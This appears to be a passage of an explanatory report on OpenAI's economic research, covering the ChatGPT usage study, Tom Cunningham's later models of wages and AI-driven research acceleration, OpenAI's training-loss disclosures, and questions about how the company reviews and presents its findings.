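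Writing was the most common topic in work-related messages, accounting for about 40 per cent of them. In about two-thirds of all writing requests, users asked ChatGPT to edit, translate or otherwise change text they supplied, rather than write something new.

The study found less use of ChatGPT for companionship and programming than popular ideas about chatbots suggest. Only 1.9 per cent of messages were about relationships or personal reflection, though that share doesn't measure how much those conversations matter to the people having them. Computer programming accounted for 4.2 per cent. In National Review, the economist Michael Strain contrasted that figure with all the talk of ChatGPT replacing human coders.

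The programming figure is a poor guide to that question because professional programmers often use AI inside specialised coding tools, which the study did not cover, or through an employer's account, which it excluded. Even at 4.2 per cent, programming accounts for about 110 million of the 2.6 billion messages sent each day.

The researchers devised a way to sort messages by what the user wanted. "Asking" means looking for information or advice, such as asking about the difference between correlation and causation. "Doing" means getting ChatGPT to produce something, such as a more formal version of an email. All other messages are classed as "expressing".

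| | All messages | Work messages |
|---|---|---|
| Asking | 49% | 35% |
| Doing | 40% | 56% |
| Expressing | 11% | 9% |

Asking was the largest category overall and was growing faster than doing, which means having ChatGPT carry out a task. But at work, doing made up more than half of messages.

### Differences between groups

OpenAI does not record users' gender, so the researchers guessed it from first names, using sources such as the US Social Security Administration's lists of baby names. In the months after ChatGPT's launch, about 80 per cent of weekly users whose names could be classified had typically masculine names. By mid-2025, 52 per cent had typically feminine names. The method leaves out users whose names are ambiguous or missing from the lists, but the method alone is unlikely to explain a change of that size.

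Users aged 18 to 25 sent 46 per cent of the messages from adults who had reported their age. The Harvard Gazette (2025) attributed nearly half of all 2.6 billion daily messages to this age group, but the data do not establish this, since younger people may be more willing to state their age. Work made up about 23 per cent of messages from users under 26. The share was higher in middle age, then fell to 16 per cent among those aged 66 and over, according to the United Nations University's summary, *What over 2.5 Billion Daily Messages Reveal About ChatGPT Use*.

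Adoption remained highest in rich countries, but between May 2024 and May 2025 it grew fastest in countries with a GDP per person of $10,000 to $40,000. Growth rates tend to be higher where few people use a product, so this shows that the gap was narrowing but not how large it remained.

Differences by education and occupation mostly concern how much people use ChatGPT for their jobs. The work shares were:

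| Group | Work share of messages |
|---|---|
| Less than a bachelor's degree | 37% |
| Bachelor's degree | 46% |
| Some graduate education | 48% |
| Computer-related occupations | 57% |
| Management and business | 50% |
| Engineering and science | 48% |
| Other professional occupations | 44% |
| Non-professional occupations | 40% |

The education gaps shrank by about half once the researchers adjusted for age, occupation and other characteristics. Graduates may use ChatGPT more for work partly because they tend to have desk jobs.

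Every figure in that table is higher than the 27 per cent work share for all users in June 2025. The figures may include earlier months, when work made up more of the total, or the people whose jobs the vendor could identify may be more career-minded than the average user. Either way, the table is better for comparing groups than for estimating how much any group uses ChatGPT for work today.

How people used ChatGPT at work also varied by occupation. In computer-related jobs, 47 per cent of work messages were classed as asking, compared with 32 per cent in non-professional jobs. Writing made up 52 per cent of work messages from managers and business staff.

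### Does ChatGPT provide "economic value through decision support"?

The economists write in the abstract that ChatGPT "provides economic value through decision support", especially in knowledge-intensive jobs. They mean that people use it as an adviser or research assistant when solving problems, and that better advice leads to better work.

About 81 per cent of work messages matched one of two broad kinds of activity. One was obtaining, recording and interpreting information, and the other was making decisions, giving advice, solving problems and thinking creatively. "Making Decisions and Solving Problems" was among the most common activities in nearly every occupation group the study could measure, including sales and administration.

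The evidence that this help has value is less direct but still useful. Hundreds of millions of people used ChatGPT every week, some of them paid, and existing users sent more messages over time. People don't usually do this with a tool that doesn't help them. In a passage quoted in *Asking, Doing, or Expressing?*, the researchers add that asking messages were rated higher than others by both the satisfaction classifier and users themselves. The users' feedback is the stronger evidence, given how little the human labellers agreed about satisfaction.

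The study does not measure the results of using ChatGPT. Its data include users' questions and some signs of whether they liked the replies, but not wages, employment, output or mistakes. Decision support raises output only if ChatGPT gives a good answer, the worker acts on it, and the decision turns out better than it would have otherwise. If a manager got a confident but wrong answer about a contract, thanked ChatGPT and signed, the exchange would look like a success in the data.

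Two 2023 studies, one by Brynjolfsson, Li and Raymond and the other by Noy and Zhang, measured productivity directly and support the claim that chatbots can help workers produce more. This paper's message counts add little to that evidence.

The researchers define asking as seeking information or advice to inform a decision, so a student who wants to know what correlation means is, by definition, receiving decision support. That may be a reasonable label, but it becomes a problem when the number of asking messages is used as evidence that ChatGPT improves decisions, because many of those messages may not have involved a decision.

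Asking was the most common kind of message overall, but among work messages, doing accounted for 56 per cent and asking for 35. This complicates the abstract's claim that decision support matters most in knowledge-intensive jobs. The claim has some support, since professionals ask more than other workers do and O\*NET's problem-solving activities include many doing messages. Even so, someone who saw only the split for work messages would probably describe ChatGPT as a tool that performs tasks and also gives advice.

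This matters for displacement because a tool that advises workers can affect employment differently from one that does their tasks. If a manager asks ChatGPT to translate a brochure, the message looks the same whether the manager would otherwise have struggled to translate it alone or paid a translator. In the second case the translator loses a commission, a kind of loss that Mishkin warned usage data can miss.

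Leaving out business products widens this gap. A company automating part of its customer service would probably use a business plan or connect OpenAI's models to its own software, rather than have staff type into personal ChatGPT accounts. OpenAI now acknowledges in *Signals individual data* (2026), its continuing release of consumer figures, that leaving out enterprise use and its coding product Codex probably underrepresents business and technical uses. The missing messages may also differ in kind, since they include many of the cases where an employer rather than a worker decides what to hand over to AI.

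The study's evidence is stronger for uses outside paid work. If nearly three-quarters of messages are personal, much of ChatGPT's benefit may come from help with homework, cooking and health questions. Economists call this household production, and most of it doesn't appear in GDP. *How People Use ChatGPT* (2026), a later study with the same title that covers India, Nigeria, Brazil and Pakistan, also suggests that much of the benefit lies outside work. Work made up roughly a fifth of conversations there, about as much as coursework, and the researchers concluded that helping employees work faster was a poor description of the value people got. These findings are a good reason to look beyond productivity, but they don't measure the benefit.

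### How OpenAI announced it

The claim is worded more strongly in the abstract than in the body of the paper, and more strongly still in the company's publicity. In the introduction, the economists "argue that ChatGPT likely improves worker output", which presents the claim as an uncertain interpretation. The conclusion also uses "likely" and says that the gains to people's welfare "could be substantial". In the abstract, which many more people will read, they "find" that ChatGPT provides economic value.

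*How people are using ChatGPT*, the announcement OpenAI published with the study, had "economic value being created" in its subtitle. It said that ChatGPT "helps improve judgment and productivity", without the "likely", and ended by saying that the findings show how ChatGPT "is creating real economic value". The next day, the host of OpenAI's event with the researchers introduced the paper in nearly the same words as the subtitle.

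The announcement is also confusing about use for work. It describes doing as "40% of usage, including about one third of use for work", which most naturally means that only a third of work messages ask ChatGPT to perform a task. The paper's figure is 56 per cent. OpenAI may have meant that a third of doing messages were for work, which would be closer to the data. But readers who take the sentence at face value will think that people at work mostly want advice, a more comfortable conclusion for a company whose product might replace workers.

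Much of the rest is accurate. OpenAI reported that about 70 per cent of consumer use was not for work, gave the correct split between asking, doing and expressing, and said plainly that the study covered only consumer plans. It also used the results to argue that access to AI should be "a basic right", a political position that the message data could not establish.

The announcement is promotional, but the paper's abstract had already claimed more than the evidence supported, so the publicity department is not solely responsible. It is unknown whether Cunningham wrote or approved that sentence, or whether he objected to how the company used it. The paper has seven authors, and any of them may have disliked the final wording.

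A company trying to sell ChatGPT to employers might have preferred not to publish that the share of messages about work was falling, or that only 4.2 per cent of messages were about programming. But WIRED's sources said OpenAI had become reluctant to release a different kind of finding, evidence of people losing work to AI, which a study of consumer messages had almost no chance of producing. *How people use ChatGPT, for work and not*, an economist's article about the paper, praises the research and its care over privacy but notes that it left the larger questions about AI's effect on the economy unanswered.

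## What Cunningham has argued about AI and the economy since leaving

Since leaving OpenAI, Cunningham has argued that economists pay too little attention to how quickly AI may improve, and that AI companies hold much of the data needed to study it. He began with *Economics and Transformative AI*, the September 2025 notes in which he announced his move to METR. He has not said that OpenAI stopped him from publishing any of these ideas, and most of the early ones are theoretical and needed no company data.

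### Forecasts that assume AI stands still

In the September notes, Cunningham distinguished uncertainty about how capable AI will become from uncertainty about how those capabilities will affect the economy. Even if everyone agreed that by a certain date AI could complete a task that takes a person a month, economists could still disagree about how many employers would use it, what it would cost, and whether the workers it replaced would find other jobs.

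He objected that prominent academic forecasts leave out uncertainty about AI's capabilities by treating AI as a one-time shock. Such a forecast typically starts with the tasks that today's AI can do and the money it saves on each. If AI could cut the cost of 5 per cent of the economy's work by a quarter, output would rise by a little over 1 per cent as firms adopted it, and then the gains would stop. But if next year's AI could do twice as many tasks, the forecast would be too low.

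In his October 2025 post, Cunningham cites as examples Daron Acemoglu's forecast of a gain of 0.06 per cent a year and Philippe Aghion and Simon Bunel's forecast of 1 per cent. Over a decade, those gains come to about 0.6 per cent and 10 per cent, so economists can disagree widely even when they all hold AI fixed. These forecasts are still useful as estimates of what existing tools could do, but they are misleading when people treat them as forecasts of AI's whole effect.

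Forecasts and financial markets gave his view less support. When he wrote the October post, forecasters on the prediction site Metaculus expected rapid progress in AI but fairly flat economic trends. Cunningham suggested that a smooth average could hide disagreement between people who expected dramatic change and people who expected little. Interest rates are harder to reconcile with his view. If investors expected to be much richer soon, they would have less reason to save now, and interest rates should rise. Research he cites found that rates had not risen. He accepted that asset prices did not seem to reflect expectations of dramatic effects, though he called them hard to interpret.

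As a remedy, he proposed more explicit forecasts of wages, employment and incomes, including forecasts that allow for much stronger AI. He compared the situation to early 2020, when a government deciding on a lockdown needed a clear idea of what would happen without one. He and a colleague discussed paying a couple of dozen economics graduate students to write five-page forecasts, with prizes for the most compelling.

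### Sharing knowledge, and what GDP misses

Cunningham also described AI as a way of sharing existing knowledge. A language model learns from what people have written, so someone who asks it about a rash or a lease can draw on what doctors and lawyers have already worked out. On this view, AI is most useful when the person asking doesn't know the answer but someone else does. This fits the large share of "asking" messages in the ChatGPT study.

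It also helps explain how AI could make people better off without raising GDP, which counts goods and services mostly at the prices people pay for them. Someone who gets good advice from a free chatbot instead of paying a lawyer $200 is better off, but $200 of legal services disappears from GDP. Total GDP may not fall, because the client may spend the money on something else and the lawyer may take on other work. But if the lawyer's spare hours go unused, GDP can fall even though everyone who wanted advice still got it.

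Researchers can estimate some of the missing value by asking people how much money they would accept to give up chatbots for a while. Brynjolfsson and colleagues did this in 2026 and found that the benefit to users was substantially larger than the companies' revenue. Cunningham's favourite measure is how quickly the best available technology improves, for example in corn yields, transistor density or file compression. If AI becomes useful for research, he expects these long-running trends to speed up before employment changes.

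AI agents can also find improvements that nobody had written down, which the knowledge-sharing account does not cover. Much of Cunningham's later work is about these improvements.

### Why wages could collapse

His most worrying argument in the September notes is that wages could collapse even while the economy grows. People and computers would compete for resources that are hard to expand, such as land and energy. He uses this formula:

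Y = (N^ρ + (L + C)^ρ)^(1/ρ)

Y is output, N is land, L is labour and C is the number of computers, counted so that one computer does the work of one person. The formula adds L and C because computers can do everything people do. ρ (rho) sets how easily land and work can replace each other. At ρ = 1 they are perfect substitutes, and the lower ρ is, the more production needs both.

Take ρ = −1, with one unit of land and one of labour. The formula becomes Y = 1 / (1/N + 1/(L + C)). Without computers, output is 1 / (1 + 1) = 0.50. With nine computers it is 1 / (1 + 1/10), or about 0.91. In a competitive market, each worker earns what one more worker would add to output, which gives these results:

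| | No computers | Nine computers |
|---|---|---|
| Output | 0.50 | 0.91 |
| Wage | 0.25 | 0.008 |
| Workers' share of income | 50% | about 1% |
| Computer owners' share | 0% | about 8% |
| Landowners' share | 50% | about 91% |

Output rises by more than 80 per cent while the wage falls by about 97 per cent. Nearly all the income goes to landowners, because work has become abundant while land has not. Workers who owned land or computers, or received some of the income through taxes, could still be well off.

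The usual reply is comparative advantage, the principle that two parties can gain from trade even if one is better at everything. Suppose that in an hour a computer can write 100 reports or check 20 invoices, while a person can write one report or check five invoices. In the time it takes each of them to check five invoices, the computer could write 25 reports and the person could write one. As long as computers are scarce, it makes sense to give the invoices to the person, who may earn a good wage.

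That argument is correct, but it shows only that people will still have some work, which may not pay a decent living. In the example, nobody would pay a person more to check five invoices than it would cost to have a computer do it in 15 minutes. If companies can keep adding cheap computers, that limit keeps falling. Cunningham's model is consistent with comparative advantage, since every worker in it still has a job, but the wage is 0.008.

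The disagreement is therefore about scarcity. People who expect wages to hold up usually assume that computing power will stay scarce, or that humans will remain much better at some tasks. Cunningham's formula includes neither assumption, and it also fixes the supply of land. If land and energy grew tenfold along with the total amount of work, the wage in the example would return to 0.25. If land and work were easier to substitute for each other (ρ = 0.5), nine computers would cut the wage by about a third, though workers' share of income would still fall to about 8 per cent.

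Cunningham's formula shows that a collapse in wages is possible but gives little indication of when it might happen. In the formula, wages start falling with the first computer because there is no task that only people can do. Cunningham later pointed to two detailed forecasts in which wages rise before they fall. In one, by Anton Korinek and Donghyun Suh, GDP triples over 15 years, and wages rise a little before collapsing once AI can do everything. In the other, from the research group Epoch AI, full automation arrives in 2034 and wages collapse later. A period of rising wages would therefore be weak evidence against an eventual collapse.

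### When AI speeds up AI research

These forecasts all depend on how fast AI improves, the subject of Cunningham's largest project at METR. In *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026) model what happens when AI helps researchers build better AI. The nine economists released the paper in July 2026 and revised it in September. They focus on "self-sustaining acceleration", in which progress keeps getting faster even if a company adds no researchers or chips. In a related note for METR, Cunningham and co-author Parker Whitfill explain that they avoided "recursive self-improvement" as a technical term because some people use it for any feedback and others only for full automation.

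The model begins with algorithmic efficiency, or how little computing power it takes to train an AI system of a given ability. By one measure, better methods cut the training needed to match GPT-2, a 2019 model, by a factor of 700 between 2019 and 2026. More efficient methods produce more capable AI, and more capable AI helps researchers find still better methods. There is also a direct effect, since past discoveries can make the next one easier or, more often, harder. Progress accelerates by itself if:

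ε(Ȧ,A) + ε(Ȧ,C) × ε(C,A) > 1

A is algorithmic efficiency, Ȧ (A-dot) is the amount researchers add to it in a given period, and C now stands for AI capabilities. Each ε is an elasticity, the percentage change in the first quantity when the second rises by 1 per cent. Suppose, using invented numbers, that the direct effect is 0.3, a 1 per cent gain in efficiency raises capabilities by 2 per cent, and a 1 per cent gain in capabilities raises discoveries by 0.2 per cent. The total is 0.3 + 0.2 × 2 = 0.7, so growth slows unless the company adds people or chips. If AI became twice as useful to researchers, the total would be 1.1 and growth would speed up.

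The threshold is 1 because growth is measured in percentages. If efficiency doubles but researchers add less than twice as much to it each year, the percentage gain shrinks. *Recursive Criticality of AI Self-Improvement* (2026) independently derives a closely related threshold from a model with delayed feedback. That makes the condition seem less likely to be an artifact of one set of equations, although neither derivation can show which side of the threshold AI is on.

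Acceleration may also be temporary. Suppose training has two necessary steps and AI can improve only one. In the paper's example, the total cost is the sum of the two steps' costs, which gives the same arithmetic as the land model with ρ = −1. Progress speeds up briefly, then stalls because the step that AI cannot improve limits it, as the fixed supply of land does in that model. Researchers could also run short of data, or of computing power for experiments.

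Cunningham and Shetty (2026), in *An Apple-Picking Model of AI R&D*, had already compared an AI agent to a robot that helps pick apples. The robot quickly clears the low branches but may not be able to reach the high ones. Cunningham and colleagues report a METR experiment that fits this comparison. Agents tried to speed up the training of a small language model. They found cheap improvements early, but their results roughly levelled off after a few thousand dollars of spending per run, while people kept finding more. The agents' curve came from a single run, so it is more an illustration than a firm measurement.

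Even if the acceleration lasted, AI might get better at coding, mathematics and other work that is easy to check without improving as fast at the messier work that makes up most of the economy. The paper cites a 2026 survey of more than 5,000 executives, nine in ten of whom reported that AI had had no effect on their firm's productivity or employment over the previous three years. A boom in AI research could therefore coexist for some time with the small economic effects that Cunningham had criticised others for forecasting.

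### How close is the threshold?

To put numbers into the model, the economists use the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many AI tests into one score. They assume that algorithmic efficiency and research inputs each triple every year, and estimate that a threefold gain in efficiency adds about 7 points to the index. Progress would then sustain itself if each extra point made research about 15 per cent more productive, because 7 points would roughly triple research effort and replace the growth in staff and chips that companies now pay for.

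They estimate that the actual gain is about 9 per cent per point. Anthropic staff had reported that AI made them four times as productive. Anthropic's best model in the comparison scored 16 points more than the one it released in February 2025, when the gain from AI was close to nothing, and sixteen increases of 9 per cent compound to a factor of four. Cunningham and colleagues conclude that AI progress was not yet self-sustaining, but that the feedback was probably getting stronger.

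Different inputs could shift the comparison in either direction. The fourfold figure is self-reported, and the economists think it is very likely too high. In METR's own survey, technical workers put the gain between 1.4 and 2 times, and a twofold gain would mean only about 4 per cent per point. But one estimate cited in the paper has algorithmic efficiency growing tenfold a year rather than threefold. Using that figure in the formula, with everything else unchanged, lowers the threshold to about 7 per cent, below the 9 per cent estimate.

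The calculation is more useful for showing which numbers matter than for deciding whether acceleration has begun. In their note for METR, Cunningham and Whitfill similarly call the calibration "very loose" and say they can't rule out a long and rapid acceleration.

### What he wants AI companies to release

Most of the missing numbers are inside AI companies. The paper includes a list of data that companies could measure and, in the economists' view, feasibly share:

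- how fast algorithmic efficiency is growing, including the computing power used to train recent models;
- how research spending divides between staff, data, experiments and running AI models as research assistants;
- how much AI contributes to research, such as the share of technical advances it produced.

The second item is OpenAI's July 2026 report that the share of its research computing power devoted to AI coding had grown 100-fold in six months. Outsiders can't use this figure without knowing the shares themselves. A rise from 0.1 to 10 per cent would make AI a major part of the research budget, while a rise from 0.001 to 0.1 per cent would leave it tiny. The economists did not know the shares, so they had to leave this growth out of their main calculation.

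Some requests would require companies to do new research. The best evidence would come from randomly giving teams different amounts of staff and computing power, but that is expensive. A cheaper option is to ask managers how much more progress they would make with twice the researchers, twice the computing power, or both. Their answers would be guesses, though better informed than an outsider's.

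Davidson (2026), in *Do scale-dependent algorithms cut against a software intelligence explosion?*, makes a similar request. Some methods help a great deal in large training runs and hardly at all in small ones, so progress measured while companies are adding chips may overstate what better methods could achieve without more chips. Davidson thinks the effect is small, but this rests on a guess about how companies measure progress. Cunningham and colleagues treat the same problem as a reason for caution and ask for efficiency figures at several scales.

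These requests concern AI research rather than jobs, so meeting them would not show whether OpenAI had held back findings about job displacement. They apply to the whole industry, including Anthropic, and not just to OpenAI.

### OpenAI's training-loss figures

On 22 November 2026, OpenAI published the training loss of its models back to GPT-3.5 in *Perplexity and Intelligence* (Pachocki, 2026). Companies rarely share such data, and Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, acknowledged that it would give competitors a clearer picture of the company's position. He proposed using loss to set shared safety standards.

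During pretraining, a language model learns to predict the next piece of text. Loss, also called log-perplexity, measures how badly it does this. If the model gave a probability p to the piece that came next, its loss on that piece is −ln p, and researchers average this over many pieces. A model that gives the right piece a 50 per cent chance has a loss of 0.69, and one that gives it 60 per cent has a loss of 0.51.

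Two days later, Cunningham, Cotra and Denain (2026) analysed the loss figures for 13 models in *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*. OpenAI had tested them all on the same text from its own codebase, and had kept that text out of training. The METR researchers fitted two straight lines to the data. Loss fell by about 0.022 a year until February 2026 and by about 0.156 a year after that, roughly seven times as fast.

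That ratio is striking partly because the earlier line was almost flat, so the recent fall, though large in its own right, is divided by a very small number. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, points out that GPT-5.2's loss was barely lower than that of GPT-4, which was released almost three years earlier. OpenAI's models improved greatly over those years, but mostly through later stages of training, which this measure leaves out.

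The pseudonymous writer gw (2026), in *gw's Shortform*, suggests that the break in the trend may reflect a backlog clearing rather than AI speeding up its own development. OpenAI had struggled to scale up pretraining for two years, and its president, Greg Brockman, had described a model from around March 2026 as the result of two years of research arriving at once. gw criticised the METR researchers for not including this possibility.

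If gw is right, the average rate over the whole period is a better guide to the future than the trend since February. That average is between 0.04 and 0.05 a year, about twice the earlier rate but less than a third of the recent one. The next few models should help test gw's explanation, because a rise caused by clearing a backlog would not continue.

The measurement may also partly explain the shape of the curve. Mowshowitz reports that Toby Ord, a philosopher who writes about AI, suspected the shape was an artefact, and that OpenAI had admitted the test set was small. OpenAI also changed how its models divide text into pieces when it moved from GPT-4 to GPT-4o. Longer pieces are harder to predict, so the change could have hidden some of the earlier progress and made the later break look sharper if OpenAI did not correct for it.

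Broader tests of ability do not show the same break. Techkoll's *METR föreslår förklaring till glappet mellan Open AI:s perplexitet och kapacitetsmåtten* (2026) describes a note of 5 December in which METR suggests that this is because models differ in how much they gain from producing more text as they work on a problem. A model could then become much better at predicting text without improving as much at tasks where it has time to reason. This is still a hypothesis, but the mismatch matters for Cunningham's model of AI research because he and his co-authors measured capabilities with one of the indices that did not break from its trend.

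On 4 December, Kaplan (2026) published Anthropic's loss curve in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, praised OpenAI's disclosure, and warned that loss has drawbacks as the basis for a safety limit. Loss figures alone also can't provide the first item on Cunningham's list, because a company can lower loss either with better methods or by using more chips. To tell the two apart, researchers need to know how much computing power went into each model.

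## How economic research is reviewed and released at OpenAI

OpenAI has publicly described how its economists choose their topics, but not who decides whether a finished paper is published. In OpenAI's *The “How” and “Why”*, the Economic Research team explains how it sets priorities and says its role is to "proactively measure and inform, but not overclaim". The post does not mention who reads drafts or who can block their publication.

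OpenAI's undated advertisement for an economist asks for someone to run their own data projects and work with other teams on "applicable takeaways" for policy and product. Another advertisement, *Senior Economist* (2025), lists internal reports, academic papers and "public-facing formats" as possible outlets for findings. So some of the work was never meant for outsiders, and the absence of a public paper doesn't show that anyone blocked publication.

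### Who the economists answer to

According to Gizmodo, WIRED reported in December 2025 that chief economist Aaron Chatterji answered to Chris Lehane, OpenAI's chief global affairs officer. Lehane is known for damage control, first for President Bill Clinton and later for Airbnb and Coinbase. The Global Affairs team deals with governments and regulators and helps "communicate OpenAI's priorities outward", according to another OpenAI job advertisement, *Global Campaigns and Special Projects Manager, Global Affairs*. Some of Lehane's own work is openly political. In a memo covered in *OpenAI's policy chief sets five AI tests for 2028* (Stanciuc, 2026), he suggested that a moratorium on data centres could become the 2028 election's equivalent of the 2002 vote for war in Iraq.

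The *Senior Economist* advertisement supports WIRED's account. OpenAI posted it in July 2025, about two months before Tom Cunningham left, and listed the job under Global Affairs. It described the team's mission as producing rigorous insights that would help shape the company's strategy and "the global conversation around AI and economic growth".

It is unclear whether the arrangement still holds. *‘Most profound shift of our lifetime’* (Constantin, 2026) describes Lehane as still leading global affairs in November 2026 but does not mention the economists. The undated economist advertisement places the same team under Finance. If the advertisement is more recent than the article, the team may have moved, though the label on the careers page could also just reflect which department pays for the post.

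Lehane also took over OpenAI's communications team on an interim basis after its chief left in January 2026, according to *OpenAI hires Uber President Jill Hazelbaker to lead communications* (Forlini, 2026). Hazelbaker was due to start in early December and report to Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president. Lehane therefore ran both government relations and communications for most of 2026, and if the 2025 arrangement lasted, he also oversaw the company's economists.

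The reporting line is not evidence that Lehane edited anything. Every corporate research team has a boss, and most bosses want the company to do well. But a boss usually has a say over budgets and promotions, so economists may avoid an awkward project without being told to.

### Where the reports appear

OpenAI doesn't consistently label this work as research or public affairs on its website. The main menu, as it appears on the *Intelligence Age* page, lists Economic Research under Research, but individual posts have various labels.

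Two of the 2026 posts on jobs appear under Global Affairs: *Modeling an AI jobs transition*, the April framework on which occupations AI might change, and *How workers are unlocking new ways of working* (2026), from September. Three others appear under Company: *How agents are transforming work* (2026), *How AI is expanding what people do at work* (2026) and *From assistance to execution* (2026). *The demand for frontier intelligence* (2026), a study of business use published on 2 December, appears under Research.

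The labels are poor evidence of who controls the work. The July and September posts belong to the same series, *Work at the Frontier*, yet one is under Company and the other under Global Affairs. The labels do affect how readers come across the findings. On its *Global Affairs* page, OpenAI invites visitors to explore its "principles and priorities" for public policy, and it published its policy agenda under the same label (OpenAI, 2026). A legislator browsing that page would find estimates of job risk alongside the positions OpenAI wants legislators to adopt.

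OpenAI also publishes work on the economy from outside Chatterji's team. Global Affairs has its own small group for long-range research and writing, which OpenAI's *Program Manager, Strategic Futures* compares to "an internal think tank". Staff can also publish essays on the company's site under their own names. Asirvatham and Mokski state in *The future of the firm* that the views are theirs and not OpenAI's. Mokski also co-wrote the December study of business use, so at least one contributor to the team's research has been able to publish personal opinions.

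### Choosing questions and controlling data

A company can skew what the public learns without falsifying any numbers, through how it chooses questions, grants access to data, reviews drafts, times releases, or presents results. The evidence about OpenAI is much better for some of these practices than for others.

The choice of question matters because two honest studies of the same customers can leave opposite impressions. One might measure how many minutes AI saves each worker, and the other how many vacancies the employer cancelled. A company that always funds the first kind of study will get many findings that are both accurate and favorable.

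Chatterji appears to have had much freedom to set the broad agenda. In iCapital's *The Bridge Ep 018, Ronnie Chatterji, OpenAI*, he recalls asking whether the job had a description and learning that he would write it himself. He then chose the team's three areas, including the future of work. That counts against the idea that Global Affairs simply gave the economists a list of flattering questions.

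OpenAI now describes the subject differently, though. In an older job advertisement, *Researcher, Economic Impacts*, now closed, it called AGI "a potential source of economic disruption". In the 2025 advertisement, it emphasised growth and the economic value of AI, but also asked for research on employment and wages. Recruiters write these texts to attract applicants, so the change suggests a shift in emphasis at most. The allegation in Jasmine Sun's New York Times essay that Lehane killed or sidelined five projects is more direct evidence, but it rests on anonymous sources.

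OpenAI controls access to its data and could misuse that control, though there is no public evidence that it has refused anyone access because it feared what they would find. Researchers can download some ChatGPT usage figures, as OpenAI's *How ChatGPT adoption has expanded* explains, but the company decides which totals and breakdowns to include. Data about employers may be the most useful for studying job displacement. For a working paper released in August 2026, OpenAI compared US public companies that had adopted its business products with those that had not, including how many people they employed. Researchers with employment figures over time could check whether hiring changed after a company adopted AI, but outsiders can't do this without OpenAI's customer records.

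### Review before publication

The best first-hand account of OpenAI's publication review comes from Miles Brundage, who left the company in October 2024. The economists had been part of the group he led until shortly before his departure. He wanted more freedom to publish, and wrote that "for me the constraints have become too much". But he also thought it reasonable for a company to set some limits. He had helped write several versions of OpenAI's publication policies, though he had not always agreed with the company's position on review.

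Cunningham gave the limits as one of several reasons for leaving, and found it hard to say which mattered most. He had already done much of what he set out to do. He also thought it difficult to be impartial about an organisation while working there, and was sure that his own analysis had been somewhat biased despite his efforts. This is relevant to economists too, because belonging to a company can bias their work even when nobody censors it.

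Based on Brundage's account, OpenAI very likely had formal publication rules in 2024 that applied to policy research. They probably covered the economists too, since their team had been part of his group. But he complained about limits in general, and a slow review that treats every paper alike reduces how much research is published without making the results look better.

WIRED's and Sun's anonymous sources claim that review favoured good news. OpenAI replied that it had only expanded the team's scope, and strategy chief Jason Kwon told staff that they should be able to talk about hard subjects. No named source has yet described an economics paper that OpenAI held back because of its findings. The anonymous accounts are some evidence of bias in review, but outsiders can't check them against a document or a specific draft.

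In October 2026, OpenAI fired three safety researchers for what it called a "breach of trust" over sensitive information, according to the Associated Press's *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (2026). The company said the firings were not about safety concerns or speaking out. The researchers dispute OpenAI's account and accuse it of putting its interests before safety. Their dispute is about communication, including with the outside evaluator METR, not economic research.

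### Timing and presentation

OpenAI plans some releases to get attention. On 27 July 2026 it published its study of people using AI for tasks outside their occupation, and Axios' *Workers are crossing job boundaries with AI, OpenAI research shows* (2026) appeared as an exclusive the same day. A month earlier, the company had released a report on jobs in the European Union on the day Chatterji spoke at a Politico event in Brussels, according to 观察者网's *OpenAI首席经济学家：欧洲就业问题没有“一刀切”答案* (2026), a Chinese article based on Politico's coverage. Universities and think tanks also plan releases this way, and a policy audience makes sense for a report on jobs.

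Holding back bad news until it no longer matters would be a more serious problem, and outsiders would find it hard to detect because they can see when a report came out but not when the economists finished it. The ChatGPT usage study appeared about eleven weeks after the last of its data, and the August 2026 enterprise report used figures from June, so OpenAI can publish quickly. If Sun's sources are right that the company held back research on a problem until it had a solution, unfavourable findings would have waited longer. That remains an allegation, and there is no public record of completion dates to check it against.

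The evidence is strongest on how OpenAI presents its research, because anyone can compare a headline with the study behind it. OpenAI announced the July study as *How AI is expanding what people do at work*, a title that settles a question its authors had left open. According to Axios, they cautioned that they could not tell whether AI was creating new work across occupations or helping people with duties they already had. They also had not measured productivity, quality or hiring.

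The enterprise report is closer to marketing. OpenAI ranks its customers by how much text its models produce per active user, which is the output it sells. It calls the top tenth "frontier firms" and describes their lead over typical firms as a gap that leaders have an opportunity to close. The same figures could also mean that most customers have found only moderate use for the product. OpenAI does disclose that the measure is a proxy for how deeply a firm uses AI, and that agents produce more text because their tasks are longer.

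Sometimes the distortion happens after publication. In *The state of enterprise AI* (2025), OpenAI wrote that "workers report" saving 40 to 60 minutes a day. Gizmodo repeated this as a finding that AI could save the average worker that much time. OpenAI's wording was more careful, but a company that features a self-reported number prominently can expect others to drop the qualification.

### How selection changes what readers see

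This example is invented and does not describe OpenAI's actual release rates. Suppose a company's economists finish 20 sound studies, half with results favourable to the company and half with unfavourable ones.

| | Finished | Released | Share released |
|---|---|---|---|
| Favourable | 10 | 9 | 90% |
| Unfavourable | 10 | 3 | 30% |
| All studies | 20 | 12 | 60% |

Readers see 12 studies, three of them unfavourable, so they will think 25 per cent of the evidence is unfavourable. The true figure is 50 per cent. Checking the published papers for mistakes won't help them, because the papers contain none.

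These numbers could arise without anyone ordering a cover-up. Suppose five people must each approve a paper, and each approves 98 per cent of favourable papers but only 80 per cent of unfavourable ones, because a cautious reader finds more to query in bad news. If they decide independently, about 90 per cent of favourable papers pass (0.98⁵), compared with about 33 per cent of unfavourable ones (0.8⁵), even though each reviewer approves most of the unfavourable papers they see.

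Publishing more does not fix the problem either. If the company doubled its research and kept the same release rates, readers would see 24 studies, and still only a quarter would be unfavourable. The mix depends on the ratio between the release rates for favourable and unfavourable studies, so the growth of OpenAI's economic research can't show whether the company releases findings selectively.

A company that finished 12 studies, found bad news in three and released all 12 would have the same list of publications as the company in the example. Critics can reasonably ask what else exists when unfavourable papers are scarce, but the shortage alone does not prove that anyone withheld them.

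### What happened in other fields

In one case in medicine, researchers could count the missing studies. *Selective Publication of Antidepressant Trials and Its Influence on Apparent Efficacy*, by Erick Turner and colleagues (2008), compared journal articles with the US Food and Drug Administration's (FDA) records of 74 published and unpublished trials of 12 drugs. The FDA had judged 38 of the trials positive, and journals published 37 of those. Of the 36 with negative or doubtful results, 22 were never published, 11 were published in a form that made them look positive, and three were published in line with the FDA's judgment. As a result, 94 per cent of the published trials appeared positive, while the FDA had judged only 51 per cent of all the trials positive.

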